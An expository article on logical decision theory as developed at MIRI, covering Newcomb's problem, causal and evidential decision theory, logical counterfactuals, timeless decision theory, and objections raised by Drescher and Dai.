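# Logical decision theory and logical counterfactuals in MIRI's early work

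## The question of what a fixed algorithm could have done

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice in which an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm is run or predicted. Philosophers have mostly debated two older theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should take the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should take the act with the best expected outcome conditional on taking it. LDT can lead to a different choice from both when other people copy the agent's reasoning or can predict its conclusion.

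Much of the work on LDT comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013, when it announced the new name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the institute's conference (MIRI 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the theory there, and later so did Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Others contributed from outside the institute on the community blog LessWrong. The best known is Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory there in 2009. MIRI's interest came from artificial intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that someone who cannot formally state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build machines that look for it in practice.

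To follow the rule, an agent has to compare two outputs of its own algorithm by working out what would happen if the algorithm returned each one. But a deterministic algorithm has only one possible output on a given input. A claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different result is a logical counterfactual, and LDT needs a way to tell good logical counterfactuals from bad ones.

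### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle behind most of this work, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in it if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

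| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing looks obviously right given the predictor's record, since one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxing looks just as obvious when the payoffs are compared within each column, because it pays $1,000 more whichever prediction she made, which philosophers call the dominance argument. Martin Gardner gave his March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick for comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended cheating.

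### Two ways to read "if"

Under both EDT and CDT, an agent should perform the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and adds up the products. The two theories differ in how they interpret "if she performs the act".

On EDT they express an ordinary conditional probability:

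EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent would give to o on learning that she had done a. With dollars standing for utility and a predictor who is 99 percent accurate, the figures for Newcomb's problem are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

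So a follower of EDT takes one box. This would hold even if the predictor were much less accurate, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever her accuracy is above 50.05 percent, as many of Gardner's readers worked out.

Nozick did not think the calculation settled anything, and he explained why with a parallel case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of S will have the gene for it. T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency towards scholarship. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so if he decides using conditional probabilities, he will choose baseball. Nozick called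 this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice gives the man evidence about who his father is but does not affect it.

CDT keeps expected utility and gets rid of that inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested the repair in a 1972 letter to his colleague David Lewis. In place of the conditional probability, the agent uses the probability of a counterfactual:

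EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The expression a □→ o stands for "if a were done, o would result". Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* distinguishes this kind of counterfactual conditional from an indicative one with a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is nearly certain, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" requires a second gunman who was ready to shoot.

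The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a mechanical way to evaluate such counterfactuals. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to her act, and a separate path runs from her predisposition through the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff. To calculate what would happen if she one-boxed, we cut every arrow into the act, set the act to "one box", and recompute the variables downstream. All other variables keep their probabilities. The operation is usually called surgery, and Pearl writes the new distribution as P(o | do(a)).

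Once surgery removes the arrow into the act, nothing connects the act with what is in box B. Let q be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q dollars, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however good she thinks the predictor is. In the case of Nozick's would-be academic, surgery cuts the arrow from the gene to the career. His choice is then no longer evidence about whether he has the gene, so he has no reason to avoid graduate school on that account.

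Two-boxers accept that they will probably leave with $1,000. Their usual reply, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Some concede that a rational person who foresaw the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, but maintain that one-boxing itself would still be irrational. On this view, preparing rationally means making oneself act irrationally later. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that something has gone wrong, since they would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use.

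### Two copies of one program

A near-infallible predictor can seem like a contrivance. The same conflict arises without one, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Two deterministic programs have the same code, and each knows this about the other. Each must cooperate or defect, once, with no communication. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
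|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither program's act has any causal effect on the other's, so surgery on the first program's act leaves unchanged the probability p that the second cooperates. Under CDT, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore worth one point more whatever p is, so both programs defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. The calculation gives weight to the payoffs 3 and 0, but neither can occur, because the same code on the same input must return the same act.

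*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) shows that the resemblance between the two problems is exact. Each of two prisoners is offered a thousand dollars, which he can take or leave, and receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each prisoner also faces a Newcomb problem with the other prisoner in the predictor's place. Lewis considered simulation the clearest example of a predictive method. The predictor makes a replica of someone, puts it in the same predicament and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. It could even be a poor one, since the agent need only think it predicts slightly better than chance for the two conceptions of rationality to conflict.

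Lewis was a two-boxer, and he would have defected against a perfect replica too. He reasoned that the other prisoner would defect or not regardless of what he did, so he was better off defecting. Soares and Fallenstein accept this reasoning for one kind of case. If a programmer can rewrite only one copy after the copying, she should make that copy defect, and CDT gives the right answer. But if she is writing the code that both copies will run, the only possible results are 1 if the code defects and 2 if it cooperates. Much of the dispute is about which of these programmers a deliberating agent resembles. For Lewis, the agent chooses only her own act, and her twin's act is part of her circumstances. Supporters of LDT think that when the agent deliberates, she is running the shared code, so her twin's deliberation must return the same result.

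Perfect copies are rare, but the argument also works for imperfect ones. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 90 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then brings 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for defecting. An artificial agent could be in a similar situation with its own programmers, who know how it works and might predict its choice with 90 percent accuracy.

### Choosing an output

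Yudkowsky states the rule of LDT as follows: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The logical output is the value an algorithm returns on a given input, considered as a mathematical fact and not as an event in one machine. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein named Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn as the idea's independent discoverers, but their 2015 paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, named Dai and Yudkowsky.

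Under this rule, an agent in the twin dilemma compares a scenario where the shared algorithm returns "cooperate" and each copy gets 2 with one where it returns "defect" and each gets 1. The agent cooperates purely out of self-interest. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is reliable because she has an accurate model of how the agent reasons, so if the algorithm returns "one box", the box is probably full. The agent therefore one-boxes, as a follower of EDT would. But for the man choosing a career, the rule gives the same answer as CDT, because his father's gene does not model his reasoning and then act on the result. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this distinction between predictors and diseases. One can picture the change as moving Pearl's surgery from the physical act to a node for the result of the computation, on which the act and the prediction both depend.

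### A supposition that mathematics rules out

Suppose that program A returns "defect" on the input it receives in the twin dilemma. Whether this was a good choice depends on what the payoff would have been if A had returned "cooperate". The corresponding question about a physical act raises little difficulty, because a hardware fault could have made one machine cooperate without violating any law of arithmetic. But the statement "A returns 'cooperate'" is about what a list of instructions yields when a machine follows it correctly. Since A returns "defect", that statement is false in the way that 7 + 5 = 13 is false, and no change to the history of the world would make it true.

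Newcomb himself came close to this difficulty in a variant that Gardner's column describes. The predictor leaves a slip of paper with an integer on it in the second box, and the agent gets the million only if the integer is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if he foresees one-boxing. This raises the question of how a choice could determine whether a number is prime. Nozick answered that even someone who believes in backward causation need not think it does, because the choice would affect only which number the predictor wrote down. LDT cannot use this answer, because it asks the agent to imagine a different value for a definite computation, and that value is as much a mathematical fact as the primality of 17.

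Adding a false statement about an algorithm's output to everything one knows does not show what would have happened if the statement were true, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose A provably does not return "cooperate", and assume that it does. The assumption implies "either A returns 'cooperate' or the agent gets a million". But A does not return "cooperate", so the agent gets a million. The same steps prove that the agent gets nothing. "If A returns 'cooperate', the agent gets 2" is therefore a theorem, but so is every other sentence that begins the same way, so the agent cannot use these theorems to work out which output is better.

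Some of these conditionals still seem much better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science: if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This sounds right, and presumably still would after someone had proved that P and NP differ, but the opposite conclusion would then follow just as readily from logic alone. Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals has the same problem, since under it a conditional is true whenever its "if" part holds in no possible world. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles and have a separate literature on them.

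Conditional probability fails for a different reason. P(o | a) is P(o and a) divided by P(a), which is undefined when P(a) is zero. An agent with a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world, including itself, gives probability zero to every act except the one it will perform. Yudkowsky and Soares patch the EDT formula by leaving acts of probability zero out of the comparison. This avoids dividing by zero, but an agent who starts out certain that she will two-box has nothing to compare two-boxing with, so she two-boxes.

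Adding a little uncertainty avoids assigning an act zero probability, but it doesn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best act can then look worse than the inferior one because of how it might come about, which has nothing to do with what it would achieve.

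The problem looks easier for an agent that has not yet worked out its own output, because it can assign some probability to each possible value. This kind of uncertainty, about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty. The agent still needs a way to reason about the outputs the algorithm does not return, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares had no formal definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical sentences.

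Surgery avoids both explosion and division by zero because it removes the link between a node and whatever determines it before setting a new value, but someone has to draw the graph first. Observation and experiment can guide this for physical causes, while a computation would require an account of which other mathematical facts change when one of them does. Supposing that A returns something other than "defect" means the twin's output has to change too, yet ordinary arithmetic presumably has to stay the same, even though it is what makes A return "defect". Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly which laws of logic such a supposition violates and how the violation affects other logical statements, though they were not sure the question was meaningful.

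## Timeless decision theory and the result of a computation (2009–2010)

Timeless decision theory (TDT) was Yudkowsky's attempt to build a graph in which an agent could intervene on the result of a computation. It keeps Pearl's causal graphs and adds nodes for the results of computations that the agent has not yet worked out, including her own decision.

The idea that similar reasoners can expect to reach the same conclusion predates timeless decision theory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. He argued that if the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are all rational and all know it, they should expect to reach the same answer, and so should pick the answer that is best when everyone picks it. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presented his theory as a formal version of superrationality. In his 2006 book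 *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that an act can be a means to an end that it does not cause, and defended one-boxing on that ground. Wolfgang Spohn reached a related view within causal decision theory, arguing that an agent whose causal model includes the beliefs and desires behind her own act can have a causal reason to one-box.

For some time Yudkowsky talked about TDT without publishing it. Dai began *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the LessWrong post that introduced updateless decision theory, by saying that there seemed little hope of seeing TDT soon. Dai then asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, and Yudkowsky answered with a short summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The 2010 paper is the long version, at well over a hundred pages.

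### Two calculators

Yudkowsky uses dice to introduce the Markov condition, a rule about independence that Pearl's graphs obey. Someone rolls a die, seals two copies of the result in envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, someone rolls another die and adds it to the number in the envelope. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope was at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph that showed only the two local rolls would wrongly make the sums independent. Adding a node for the number in the envelopes, with an arrow to each sum, corrects the error. Once we know that number, learning one sum tells us nothing more about the other. Statisticians say that the common cause "screens off" its effects from each other. So if two events still correlate after we have observed everything they have in common, the graph must be missing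 a node.

In the next example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. They will display the answer at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them. You have inspected both machines transistor by transistor and are satisfied that they will multiply correctly. You have not done the multiplication yourself, but someone trustworthy has told you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

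You now know every physical cause that the two displays share. You think there is a 50 percent chance that 669,186 will appear in Mongolia and a 50 percent chance that it will appear on Neptune. The displays will almost certainly match, so the chance that it will appear in both places is 50 percent. But by the Markov condition, your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other, which would make the chance 25 percent.

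Yudkowsky brings out the mistake with bets. These are his tickets, with what each would be worth under the two views:

| Ticket | If the displays were independent | If they must match |
|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669,168 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if both of these happen | $25 | $0 |
| $2.10 if at least one of them happens | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

You might eagerly pay $1 for either of the first two tickets, but you would not pay ten cents for the $100 ticket. You would happily pay $2 for the last ticket, which he calls free money. Someone who relied on a graph with only physical nodes would pay up to $25 for a ticket that cannot win and would turn down a guaranteed profit of ten cents.

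So the displays need another common ancestor, and no physical one is left to add. Yudkowsky adds a logical node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but we can infer its value from anything downstream of it, such as a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. *Ingredients* applies the same reasoning to three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we take them as evidence about a single correct answer and conclude that it is probably 56,088.

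Some statisticians would object to giving the product of two numbers a probability, since it is a fixed value and either is 669,186 or isn't. Yudkowsky replies by offering the objector two gambles. In the first, she dies if the product is 669,186. In the second, she survives only if a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Anyone sensible who had not done the multiplication would choose the first gamble, and so would be assigning a probability well below 15/16 to the product being 669,186. The product is 669,186, so she would die, but she would still have chosen well. More gambles like this would show that her degree of belief is close to 50 percent.

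This is logical uncertainty, which an agent would not have if she immediately knew every consequence of her beliefs. Yudkowsky gave no general method for setting the probabilities and wrote that, for the moment, "ask a human mathematician" would do. He claimed only that our uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, and that a graph should represent it that way. He did not think that the product of two numbers physically affects anything on Neptune.

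He also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm whose output varies with its inputs. A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs filled in, like 678 × 987, so it has the same output wherever anyone runs it.

### The agent's decision as a logical node

The calculator example shows that an observer sometimes needs logical nodes. TDT also requires an agent to represent her own decision as one. Yudkowsky argues for this with a causal decision theorist named Bob, who watches a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. Whenever a player takes only box B, Bob correctly predicts that it will be full. When his own turn comes, he removes the arrow leading into his act from his causal graph and calculates as though the box's contents were unrelated to his choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case, given that the original graph worked for the previous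 thousand rounds. Medical researchers, by contrast, flip coins to assign patients to treatments because they know that their own choices have causes, which might be related to the patients' health.

The paper makes the shared computation explicit with the example of Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy, and fills box B if and only if the copy takes one box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. He and the copy are like the two calculators. An observer could inspect Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., remain unsure what he will choose, and still be sure that he and the copy will choose alike. The two choices therefore need a common logical node.

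*Ingredients* compresses the whole theory into three sentences, which amount to three steps:

1. Express your uncertainty as a causal graph, with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. Condition on what you know about the starting state of your own decision computation, which screens off whatever led up to the decision.
3. To evaluate an option, perform surgery on the node for that computation's output.

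Written as a formula, the agent returns

argmax_A Σ_O U(O) × P((this computation yields A) □→ O | rest of the universe)

The operator argmax_A picks the action A that makes the sum largest. The formula resembles the one for CDT, but the "if" part of the counterfactual is "this computation yields A" instead of "I do A". "This computation" refers to the calculation that the formula itself describes. A program can refer to itself in this way by using the diagonal technique that Kurt Gödel used to construct self-referential sentences.

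In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky explains why the agent needs surgery and cannot simply assume an output and see what follows. Suppose an agent has seven actions, A1 to A7, worth 1 to 7 points respectively. She evaluates A7 first, then assumes that she chooses A6. She knows that she always chooses the best action and that A7 is worth 7, so she concludes that A6 is worth at least 7, although it is worth 6. Each step is valid, but she reaches the false conclusion by reasoning backwards from the choice to the grounds for making it. Surgery blocks this by cutting the output off from everything that leads to it, while everything that follows from it still changes. Yudkowsky thought the cut might also be what stops the formula from endlessly modelling its own output in order to decide that output.

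### One box, but chew gum

In Andy's problem, the logical node has arrows to his choice and to the copy's choice, which determines what goes into box B. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills box B, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If the output is "two boxes", both of them take two boxes and he leaves with $1,000. So he takes one box. Under CDT, he would cut the graph lower down, at his physical act at 8 a.m., and the copy's choice would stay the same whichever act he considered.

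A theory that one-boxes only because it treats every correlation as a reason to act would do badly elsewhere, as Nozick's would-be academic showed. Yudkowsky uses a similar case about chewing gum. He avoids the better-known version, in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find it hard to set this aside. In his story, one study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people susceptible to abscesses and also makes them tend to chew gum:

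| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

No weighted average of 89 and 8 percent equals 90 percent, so the two studies can't have sampled quite the same people. Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene, and test-tube experiments show that saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria responsible.

The older theories give different answers. Suppose that half the population has the gene, including 95 percent of chewers and 5 percent of non-chewers. A follower of EDT who knows nothing else about herself expects an 85 percent chance of death if she chews gum and a 15 percent chance if she doesn't, so she avoids it. A follower of CDT gives herself a 50 percent chance of having the gene in either case. She therefore expects a 48.5 percent chance of death if she chews gum and a 55 percent chance if she doesn't,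 so she chews it.

Applying TDT here takes care because nobody in the story copies or predicts the agent. Yudkowsky first asks how the correlation could last. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who had read the research would chew gum, and chewing it would no longer be evidence of the gene. So he invents a population in which people without the gene reason evidentially and avoid gum, while people with the gene run a different procedure, X, and chew it. In his graph, the gene affects the risk of abscesses and determines which procedure a person runs. The graph has no arrow from the gene to either procedure's output, because a gene can't change what a fixed computation returns.

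An agent who runs X can consider what would happen if X returned "avoid gum". Everyone who runs X would then avoid gum. They would still have the gene, so 99 percent of them would die instead of 89 percent. Even if the agent does not know whether she has the gene, she can see that avoiding gum would raise her risk of death by ten percentage points if she has it and three if she doesn't, so she chews gum. X must return the same answer for her as for everyone else who runs it, so she cannot conclude that she would probably lack the gene if she avoided gum.

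In a more ordinary version, the gene would lead people to chew gum by making them crave it, and the second of the three steps would matter most. When the agent notices that she wants gum, she already has evidence that she carries the gene, and her choice adds no more. The philosopher Ellery Eells had used the same argument, the "tickle defence", to show that followers of EDT would chew gum too. But when he developed it further, he concluded that they would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. TDT avoids this conclusion because knowing one's starting state does not screen off a copy's choice, just as inspecting the calculators does not screen off their displays. The argument assumes that the agent can observe her own desires. In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky conceded that the theory as he had formulated it did not cover agents who can't.

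Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the genetic cases, where they accept the dominance argument. According to TDT, the prediction depends on the agent's computation and the gene doesn't. Yudkowsky notes that a follower of CDT already treats the cases differently if she can commit herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor has examined her, but she would see no point in binding herself to avoid gum.

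One could object that TDT assumes its answer by drawing the graph so that the copy's choice changes along with the agent's. Yudkowsky replies that the Markov condition leaves no alternative. If you know your own source code and the predictor's, and your choice still correlates with the predictor's, then the graph is missing a common ancestor of the two choices. He invited critics to produce another graph that fits the facts. For exact copies, this is hard to fault as an argument about what to believe, but it doesn't settle what to do. A follower of CDT can accept the logical node, use it to predict that her copy will choose as she does, and still cut the graph at her physical act because she thinks she controls only that act. Yudkowsky says in the 2010 paper that someone can use its diagrams without adopting its decision rule.

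### Worlds the agent does not know to be impossible

Yudkowsky's case for moving the cut depends partly on what an agent must imagine under each theory. When Bob works out what he would get by taking one box, he imagines taking it and finding it empty. If the predictor has run an exact copy of him, this is a world where one computation returns two different outputs, and Bob can see that no such world is possible. Yudkowsky compares this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians could reason coherently about the theorem being false before anyone had proved it, but once they had a proof, assuming it was false led to a contradiction.

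Yudkowsky admits that TDT also involves imagining the impossible. A timeless agent who will take one box has to consider what would happen if her computation returned "two boxes", which it cannot do. All but one of the options she considers describe impossible worlds, but she does not know which ones while she is still deciding. Causal agents, he claims, imagine worlds they can already know to be impossible.

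This answer works less well for an agent who can predict herself. She may remember what she chose when she faced the same problem yesterday, or have a proof about her own source code. Yudkowsky says that she still does not know her decision as a logical fact if she admits "the tiniest possibility that thinking will change her answer". That seems fair when she is guessing from memory, but much less convincing for a deterministic program that has proved what it will return. Such a program might doubt the proof, but if the proof is sound, no further thinking can change the answer. The timeless agent can then know that two-boxing is impossible, just as Bob can know that he and his copy cannot disagree. The remaining difference seems to be effort, since anyone can see that exact copies must agree, while finding out what a particular program returns may take a lot of calculation.

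The agent could still do the calculation by surgery, but she could no longer use her ignorance to explain why these imagined worlds are better guides than Bob's.

Yudkowsky has other reasons for preferring them. One is that a timeless agent's predictions would hold up if she tried something different out of curiosity. If she took two boxes once, she would get the $1,000 she expected. By contrast, a follower of CDT who knows that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 rounds, and uses that figure, thinks that taking both boxes gives her a 63 percent chance of $1,001,000. She would also accept a $100 side bet that returns $500 if the box is full, and she would lose it. To avoid the bet, she has to foresee that she will two-box and expect the box to be empty, and she has to revise that expectation if she decides to try one-boxing once.

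Yudkowsky imagines that a causal decision theorist might reply that the proper test is for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the button for her, and that in this test it is better to end up with both boxes. He accepts that no experiment can settle the dispute, because the theories disagree only about the consequences of decisions that the agent does not make. Since nobody can observe these counterfactual consequences, he thinks we should adopt a rule for counterfactuals that gives good results when we use it to make decisions. This argument is unlikely to persuade a two-boxer who thinks that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

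In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky also answers Gardner's variant, where the million depends on whether a number is prime. He agrees that no choice can change whether a number is prime, but says that nothing we do can change our own decisions either. Something changes when it is one way at one time and different later, like an egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight, but a decision only ever has one value. He thinks an agent determines what her computation returns without changing it, and determines the future in the same way.

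### Arrows for imperfect predictors

The paper leaves the full formal algorithm for later because Yudkowsky wants to add further steps, related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Under this idea, an option should still look best when you suppose that you have decided to take it.

The graph is also provisional for any predictor who does not run an exact copy. A predictor might use a shortcut, as the schoolboy Gauss reportedly did when he found that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's own computation, one node can represent both. But a predictor who is wrong once in a thousand games is computing something else, so Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. The arrow points this way because changing the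 agent's computation would change the prediction, while changing the prediction would not change the agent's behaviour.

Yudkowsky called this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspected that causal graphs were the wrong tool. Suppose that A causes B, B causes C, and C causes D, each with some randomness. Someone who knows that A happened can still learn more about D by checking C. But if A logically implies B, B implies C, and C implies D, then knowing A is enough to establish D. Causal graphs represent uncertain physical mechanisms efficiently, but he did not think they were obviously suited to related mathematical propositions. He wrote that if someone found a case where his arrow led an agent to imagine a knowably inconsistent world, it would be necessary to junk the solution and look for another.

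*Ingredients* had already acknowledged similar gaps. Yudkowsky did not have a general way to draw the graph for computations that depend on other computations, or for those that reason about others without simulating them. He still considered TDT an improvement on CDT, and complained that CDT's defenders take the whole set of counterfactual probabilities as given.

### Drescher and the digit of pi

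Drescher told Yudkowsky in 2009 that he found TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew, including his own. In February 2010 he published an objection to it on LessWrong, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. Under TDT, the agent treats her choice as fixing the output of her own computation and of all computations that depend on it. Drescher had asked what "depend" means here, and Yudkowsky had answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output.

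In Drescher's counterexample, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor runs two computations. D is an infallible simulation that shows whether the agent will take only the large box if she sees $1,000,000 in it. E checks whether a randomly selected digit extremely far along in pi is zero. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of these is true. The agent knows the rule and which digit it is, but she can't calculate the digit, so at first she gives zero a 10 percent probability. Then she sees the million in the large box.

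She can now reason that if she takes one box, D is true and, since the box is full, E must be false. If she takes both, D is false, so E must be true and the digit must be zero. She can infer the digit by supposing an output for her own computation, so the digit depends on her choice in Yudkowsky's sense. If she cared enough about the digit being zero, she would take both boxes to make it zero, which is absurd.

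Over many rounds of this game, each with a different digit, one-boxers and two-boxers would face a zero equally often, about one time in ten. But the one-boxers would find the million about nine times in ten, and the two-boxers only about one time in ten.

Yudkowsky called this an unfinished part of the theory and suggested two repairs. The first was to construct a complete graph of mathematics showing which facts make others true. The second, which he preferred, was to separate what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by looking. Only because she has seen a full box does she know that exactly one of D and E is true. If the box is a physical node with one arrow from D and another from E, then surgery on her decision changes D and the contents of the box but does not change pi.

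Drescher doubted that anyone could maintain the separation. Suppose someone gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and reads on the screen that it is true. She has learned a mathematical fact by looking at a physical object, and if her decision theory forbade her to use it, she would presumably make even worse mistakes. Or suppose the predictor has simulated the universe from its initial conditions, found that the large box ends up full, and told the agent so while her eyes are closed. She now knows a mathematical fact about what a program does, and the original problem returns.

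In the same discussion, Yudkowsky tentatively proposed a more general rule that an agent's computation controls something only if the correlation between them doesn't come from someone having already run the computation. He applied it to a Prisoner's Dilemma where a reliable informant has simulated the agent and her opponent and reports that they will make the same move. The opponent is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Yudkowsky thought the agent had no reason to cooperate with it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if the report is reliable, the only possible results are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the agent should cooperate.

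The rule might handle the example, but Drescher's question about dependence remains. Arrows in a causal graph have a direction. Earthquakes set off burglar alarms, so we can infer an earthquake from an alarm, but alarms don't cause earthquakes. Classical logic has no such direction, since "if not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B" are all equivalent. Yudkowsky conceded that the agent's choice is ultimately just as constant as the digit of pi, and that changing either one makes the model equally inconsistent, even though it seems natural to hold pi fixed and let the choice vary. For Drescher, saying exactly what to hold fixed meant solving the whole problem of counterfactuals. TDT was supposed to get its counterfactuals from the graph, but drawing the graph apparently requires already knowing them.

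### Dai's submitted program

*Ingredients* also said that TDT was reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who followed it and could rewrite her own code would have no reason to switch to another theory. Yudkowsky made this claim for problems where the payoff depends only on the type of decision the agent makes, not on any other feature of her algorithm. In the comments on the post, Dai described a game that seemed to refute the claim.

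Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for a superhuman predictor, has two programs that run TDT and invites you to submit a third. The programs will play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega's programs get to read the source code of yours, but neither of them knows whether it is playing against your program or against the other TDT program, and it considers the two equally likely. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

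| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you submit a program that runs CDT, which will defect. If one of Omega's TDT programs cooperates, it gets 5 against the other TDT program, which also cooperates, and 0 against yours, for an average of 2.5. If it defects, its opponent defects in either case and it gets 1. So Omega's programs cooperate, and your program earns 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, all the programs cooperate and yours earns 5.

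You should therefore submit the CDT program, even if you follow TDT yourself. Dai added that if you had to play in person and could modify yourself, and the stakes were high enough, you would rewrite yourself to follow a theory that defects in this game. Just deciding to defect would not work, because Omega's programs reason as you do and you would have to expect them to defect too. But they can't modify themselves, so rewriting your code does not imply that they will rewrite theirs.

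Yudkowsky replied that if he wanted to defend his original claim, he would say this game was outside the class of problems it covered. He had designed TDT for dilemmas in which Omega responds directly to what the agent does. In Dai's game, Omega's programs respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs, so two agents who both defect can face different payoffs if different algorithms led them to defect. He also wondered whether the TDT programs would cooperate, since they might adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. This raised the question of who moves first when each side reasons about how the other will reason, which he listed as an open problem.

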